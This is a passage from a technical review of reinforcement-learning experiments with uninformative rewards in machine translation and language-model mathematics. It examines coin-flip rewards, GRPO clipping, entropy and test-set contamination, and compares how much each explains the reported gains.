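The chrF++ score rose in all 13 languages tested. With the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, the gains ranged from 0.12 for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese, and half were 1.13 or less. Training on 10,000 news sentences instead gave similar results for the languages that had gained most, including 4.88 points for Traditional Chinese. These gains therefore did not depend on training with sentences from the same collection as the test.

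Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also asked people to compare 50 pairs of translations per language without knowing which system had produced them. For Traditional Chinese, where the smaller system had gained 3.94 points, the raters preferred the trained version in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. They showed no significant preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where the gains were between 0.41 and 1.98 points. This is good evidence of improvement in Traditional Chinese, but that language is an unusual case because NLLB-200 often mixes it up with Simplified Chinese. The trained system may mainly have become better at using the right characters.

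The paper's figures do not support its claim that gains tend to be largest where the original system is weakest, a pattern that would fit Kiegeland and Kreutzer's view that a reward helps most when a model has much left to learn. With Traditional Chinese left out, the correlation between starting score and gain is +0.67, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. Swahili had the highest starting score, at 59.0, and gained 2.30 points, while Yoruba started at 24.5 and gained almost nothing. Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, however.

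Long training also exposed a drawback of dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Without early stopping, the chrF++ score for Tibetan fell below 2 during a 10,000-step run. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues explain that the sampled translations eventually all received nearly the same reward, so tiny differences caused large updates. Those differences probably had little to do with translation quality.

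Liu and colleagues also had people judge translations from the model trained with all three parts of their reward. For translation from Azerbaijani into Portuguese, raters preferred the trained model's version in 42% of cases and found the two versions equally good in 34%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. Here too, the translations seem to have improved once the reward penalised the faults that MetricX had missed.

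### Controls without an informative reward

None of these studies includes a random reward among its main experiments, so their comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards. In the experiment by Donato and colleagues, training on BLEU raised the BLEU score by 2.0 points and training on BLEURT lowered it by 0.6. The same figures would result if training with MAD added 2.0 points whatever the reward, and the BLEURT reward then took away 2.6. The comparison shows that the choice of reward matters, but not how much of a gain would remain if the reward carried no information.

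Most of the newer studies compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on human translations. Feng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning scored higher on COMETKiwi, by 1.5 points for translation into English and 2.2 for Chinese. Reinforcement learning did about as well when the model translated without writing out its reasoning first. They concluded that the gains came mainly from reinforcement learning itself. Their experiment separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of written reasoning, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the other effects of training a model on its own outputs.

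Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. They gave language models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for rare languages, and used chrF as the reward. On varieties of Romansh seen in training, a Qwen3 model scored 0.60 after supervised training and 0.52 after reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. On five unrelated languages not seen in training, it scored 0.09 after supervised training and 0.27 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.18 before either. Supervised training had apparently made the model worse at using the dictionaries and examples for a new language.

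Another of their experiments kept the chrF reward but removed these materials from the prompts. The reward then levelled off at about 0.29 after 50 steps, compared with 0.68 when the model had all the materials. Šnajdr and colleagues take this to mean that the model had nothing to learn from and stayed close to its untrained level. But on two Romansh varieties held out from training, this model scored 0.38, while the untrained model without the materials scored 0.24. Training therefore helped even without a dictionary, and a comparison with a random reward would have shown whether the chrF reward was responsible.

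The round-trip study comes closer to a control without a reward, because Attia and Fikri also used ordinary supervised learning to train NLLB-200 to recover the original English sentence from its own translation. The table gives average chrF++ scores for translation from English. These were calculated from the individual scores for six languages because the printed averages for the untrained systems do not match those scores.

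| Training | 600 million parameters | Gain | 1.3 billion parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.46 | | 35.47 | |
| Round trip, supervised | 35.15 | +1.69 | 37.17 | +1.70 |
| Round trip, chrF++ reward | 36.49 | +3.03 | 38.18 | +2.71 |

The supervised round trip achieved more than half of the gain without a reward. This resembles the early MIXER experiments, where a supervised method that exposed the model to its own output achieved most of the improvement. But the supervised round trip still provides the English sentence the model should have produced, so it controls for reinforcement learning but not for the information in the reward.

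Liu and colleagues tested a form of self-training in which the reward determined the training data. LLaMAX produced 32 translations of each sentence, then underwent supervised training on the one with the highest reward. This raised spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, while reinforcement learning with the same reward reached 19.49. Self-training thus achieved about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which supports Choshen and colleagues' suggestion that reranking could provide much of the same benefit. Training on one of the 32 translations picked at random would have shown how much of that 70% depended on the reward.

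## Language models that improve under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported a much larger counterpart, in mathematics, to the constant-reward experiment of Choshen and colleagues. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight language model specialised in mathematics, and rewarded its answers by coin flip. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

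Shao and colleagues used GRPO with 16 answers per problem. They kept the other settings fixed and changed only which answers received a reward of 1:

| Rewarded answers | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Answers that match a common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Each answer with a chance of 50% | +21.4 |
| Any answer with a result in the required box | +13.8 |

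The random reward improved few other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when the reward went to correct answers, and Llama 3 models mostly gained little or got worse without an informative reward.

### Why a coin flip changes the model

Under GRPO, a constant reward leaves the model unchanged, but rewards assigned by coin flip make some answers in a group more likely and others less likely, regardless of their content. The opposite flips are equally probable, so the updates average to zero. Individual updates still move the model in the same kind of random walk that a constant reward causes under REINFORCE.

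Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised answers are correct too. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore does not explain why random rewards help.

They also varied the chance of a reward. Chances of 70%, 50%, 30% and even 0.1% all eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while a chance of zero, which gives every answer the same reward, changed nothing. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups in each batch contains a rewarded answer. In that group, the rewarded answer has an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 have −0.26 each.

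Most experiments with uninformative rewards have turned out differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and describe the information left in a reward by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that get a reward and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that do not. A perfect check has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the reward for 40% of the problems, which leaves a J of 0.2. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With half the rewards reversed, it did not learn. A little information was enough in that experiment, but none was too little, so the gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs a special explanation.

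### A low starting score

The model improved partly because it had scored well below what it could do before this training. Shao and colleagues noticed that it then wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although no program ran the code and the model had to make up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of the answers contained code. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift alone would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, nearly half the gain.

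Changing the prompt produced similar improvements without any training:

| Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 49.4% |
| Another research group's prompt | 63.2% |
| Answer forced to begin with a sentence announcing Python | 64.4% |
| Latin placeholder text before the problem | 68.8% |

The model trained with random rewards reached 70.8%, only 2 points more than the untrained model scored with the placeholder text in its prompt. Shao and colleagues found that other meaningless text did not always help, so this prompt was a lucky choice. Better formatting explains only part of the prompt's effect, because the share of answers that the scoring program could read rose by 5 points.

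Writing code can make a model less accurate. When Shao and colleagues forced Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to begin its answers with the sentence about Python, its accuracy fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training that strengthens what a model already tends to do can therefore help Qwen2.5-Math but have no effect on Llama or harm it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced much of the low starting score to the chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's question from the model's reply. The base model had not learned to use these markers, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they were included. Without the template and with greedy decoding, the untrained model scored about as high as the trained models did after training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues.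 Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

These results explain why the models had so much room to improve, but not why random updates would improve them. If a habit starts at 65%, the two-token random walk makes it dominant in only about 57% of runs and eliminates it in the rest. A consistent gain requires something that biases the updates toward the habit.

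### Clipping

Shao and colleagues looked for this bias in clipping, which GRPO uses to limit its updates. The model goes through eight updates between one batch of answers and the next, so each token's probability moves away from its value when the answer was written. Clipping stops GRPO from raising a rewarded token's probability once it has risen more than 20% above that value, and from lowering a penalised token's probability once it has fallen more than 20% below it.

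With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes balance while the probability stays within 20% of its earlier value. Above that range only downward pushes remain, and below it only upward ones, so clipping tends to pull the token back. The limits depend on how likely the token was:

| Probability at the time of writing | Only upward pushes below | Only downward pushes above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
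| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can raise the first token's probability but never lower it. Over many batches, this should favour whatever the model already does most often, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

In their experiments with clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose and accuracy improved consistently. Without clipping, the probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not improve on average. The comparison is weak because two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third switched clipping off without reducing the number of updates, and some of those runs improved a lot while others got worse.

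Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their original paper. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

By then, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had disputed it in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model with largely the same settings and got nearly the opposite result: it often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and about 0.1% on average. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

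The calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping account than it looks, because it does not establish how much of the clipping effect points in a consistent direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part keeps changing direction and averages to zero. A clipping effect 17 times smaller that always pointed the same way would catch up after about 17², or 290, updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. The experimental disagreement is a more serious problem for the clipping account, although results vary so much between runs that chance may have misled either group.

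Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because they write few wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. They measure the damage as the push towards correct answers that random rewards take away. For n correct answers in a group of 16, the expected damage is

n × (16 − n) / 16

which is 4 for eight correct answers and 3 for twelve. But this is exactly the push that a correct reward would have provided, so on average random rewards give correct answers no push at all, however strong the model is. Their formula can explain why training fluctuates less when nearly all the answers are correct. It does not explain why a model improves.

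### Lower entropy

Choshen and colleagues suspected that sharpening a translation model was enough to raise its score. Several groups have since tested this idea directly on language models. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, lowered the entropy of language models without using any correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues tried three methods:

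- They fine-tuned the model on its own outputs to make its token distributions sharper.
- They used reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward.
- They adjusted the model's raw scores while it was writing, without training it.

Agarwal and colleagues report that, with the second method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat its performance after GRPO with 60,000 labelled examples. The third method also improved a larger Qwen model on a difficult scientific programming benchmark. It sharpens the distributions without changing the parameters, so it is close to the test that was missing from the translation dispute.

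However, a reward for low entropy does carry information, because it ranks answers by the model's own confidence, and confident answers may be correct more often. Some of the gains also came from low starting scores. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which used a similar training method, attributes the very large gains of the Qwen2.5-Math models to their initial failure to follow instructions, which had put their scores at or near zero. It also reports strong gains for models that already followed instructions.

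Raising entropy can also improve accuracy. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang investigates an earlier experiment in which training with an entropy term and no reward for answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 27.4 points. In the random-reward runs of Chen and colleagues, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve either way. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little. They explain that a model may put most of its probability on wrong answers to hard problems, and sharpening then reinforces those answers.

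Lower entropy therefore cannot be the general cause of the gains, though it may contribute when the model's most probable answers are usually right. In translation, Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that a constant reward made the cross-domain model's output distribution extremely peaked without improving the model.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the MATH-500 results, that Qwen2.5 had already seen the problems. They tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. For comparison, they used a version of LiveMathBench published after Qwen2.5.

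| Model and test | Reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A model can hardly guess the exact wording of half the problems, so many of them must have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data. Combining this with the clipping account, Wu and colleagues suggest that memorised answers have a high probability, which protects them from updates that would lower it, and that random rewards help the model retrieve these answers once it has learned the answer format.

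To test this, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions and trained the same model on 700 of them. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and those gains mostly disappeared on ten-step ones.

However, the new problems were not just new to the model but also different in kind from those in MATH-500. They were long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, which the model could almost never get exactly right, so in the correct-reward runs Wu and colleagues rewarded answers for being close. Random rewards might have failed because the model had no reliable way to do such calculations, even if memory played no part in its gains on MATH-500.

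Results from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fit the contamination account but have a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but gains from uninformative rewards largely vanished on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models. Each year has only 30 problems, and the 2025 set may also be less suited to the model's usual methods. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it had learned methods as well as answers.

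Two more papers show how hard it is to isolate memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen models for layers that switch them from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes that such improvements come from memory. Chen and colleagues argue against contamination as the explanation for the gains, because random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers. Without clipping, this model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down. But they also write that both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed contamination on this test, so the result mainly shows that the effect extends beyond Qwen.

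### Identical answers and coin flips

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid memorised answers. They trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points, including one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the model had started on a curated mixture with more task-focused text.

In Mao and colleagues' most controlled experiment, each version wrote a set of answers, coin flips assigned the rewards, and both versions then trained on the same answers and rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times. The last column is calculated from their averages and best results.

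| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best run's gain | Mean gain of the other 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | +66.5 | +0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | +11.5 | +2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | +43.5 | +11.7 |

The most striking result is the 80.0% that the later version reached by training on the earlier version's answers. But this was one run of 16, and it accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain. The difference between the versions is more convincing when both trained on the later version's answers, because it remains large even when the best run is excluded.

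This experiment is evidence against Chen and colleagues' explanation. Both versions trained on the same wrong answers with the same accidental rewards, so the number of those rewards cannot explain the difference. Something about the later version made it respond more strongly to the same updates.

The later version gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs when it trained on new answers it generated itself. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Results also varied widely among twelve versions saved during the curated stage of training. Only three gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8.

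An average gain may not mean that training favoured correct answers. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain 86.5, so large changes with no preferred direction could raise the average. This applies less to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started near 50%.

Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. But picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy does use the correct answers, much as early stopping on development BLEU did in the translation experiments. The averages are therefore the results to expect from random training, although the best runs show that higher accuracy is possible.

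The problems were new, so OLMo 2's gains cannot have come from memorised answers to leaked test questions. They could still have come from familiarity with this type of problem, since the large gains appeared only after the model had trained on task-focused text. The experiment also does not show how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from memory.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and write the final number on a separate line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, but never exceeded 23% when they removed the instruction too. The model had no questions to answer during training, so it cannot have practised solving problems or recalled particular solutions. It may have become more consistent in reasoning step by step and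 giving its answer in the expected form. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be as superficial as a better decoding strategy.

### How the two disputes compare

In both fields, the gain from an uninformative reward depends heavily on the starting model and the test:

| Experiment | Informative reward | Uninformative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues, familiar text | +0.42 BLEU | +0.41 BLEU |
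| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, unfamiliar text | +2.27 BLEU | 0.00 BLEU |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +29.1 points | +21.4 points |
| Mao and colleagues, OLMo 2 after general pretraining | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |

The translation model that improved under a constant reward was already good at its task, and so was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When a model had more to learn, as with Kiegeland and Kreutzer's model on unfamiliar text or the earlier version of OLMo 2, only an informative reward produced a large gain. The choice of test data also matters in both fields. Choshen and colleagues tested their model on the kind of text it was trained on, and many MATH-500 problems were already in Qwen2.5's training data.

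The gains are not comparable in size, partly because the tasks differ. In mathematics, an early choice, such as whether to write code, can affect hundreds of later tokens and determine whether the answer is marked correct. Translation has no equivalent choice, and most changes of wording affect BLEU only slightly. Language models also often produce answers by sampling, which benefits more from sharpening than greedy decoding or beam search does.

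Choshen and colleagues also used a different algorithm, REINFORCE without GRPO's clipping, so even if clipping explains Qwen's gain, it cannot explain their gain of 0.41 BLEU points. The two results may have little in common except that a model improved without information about quality.

The newer papers make little use of the translation dispute. Shao et al. cite Choshen et al. among the works suggesting that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, but they don't cite the reply by Kiegeland and Kreutzer. Wu et al. and Mao et al. cite neither paper. The reply would have been useful to them because it had already shown that a reward that looks unnecessary on familiar material can be essential on unfamiliar material.

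The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including uninformative rewards as controls. Uninformative rewards would also suit the recent translation experiments with GRPO, such as those of Feng and colleagues. This control would need many runs, all included in the average, because a single lucky run can make an ineffective method appear to work.
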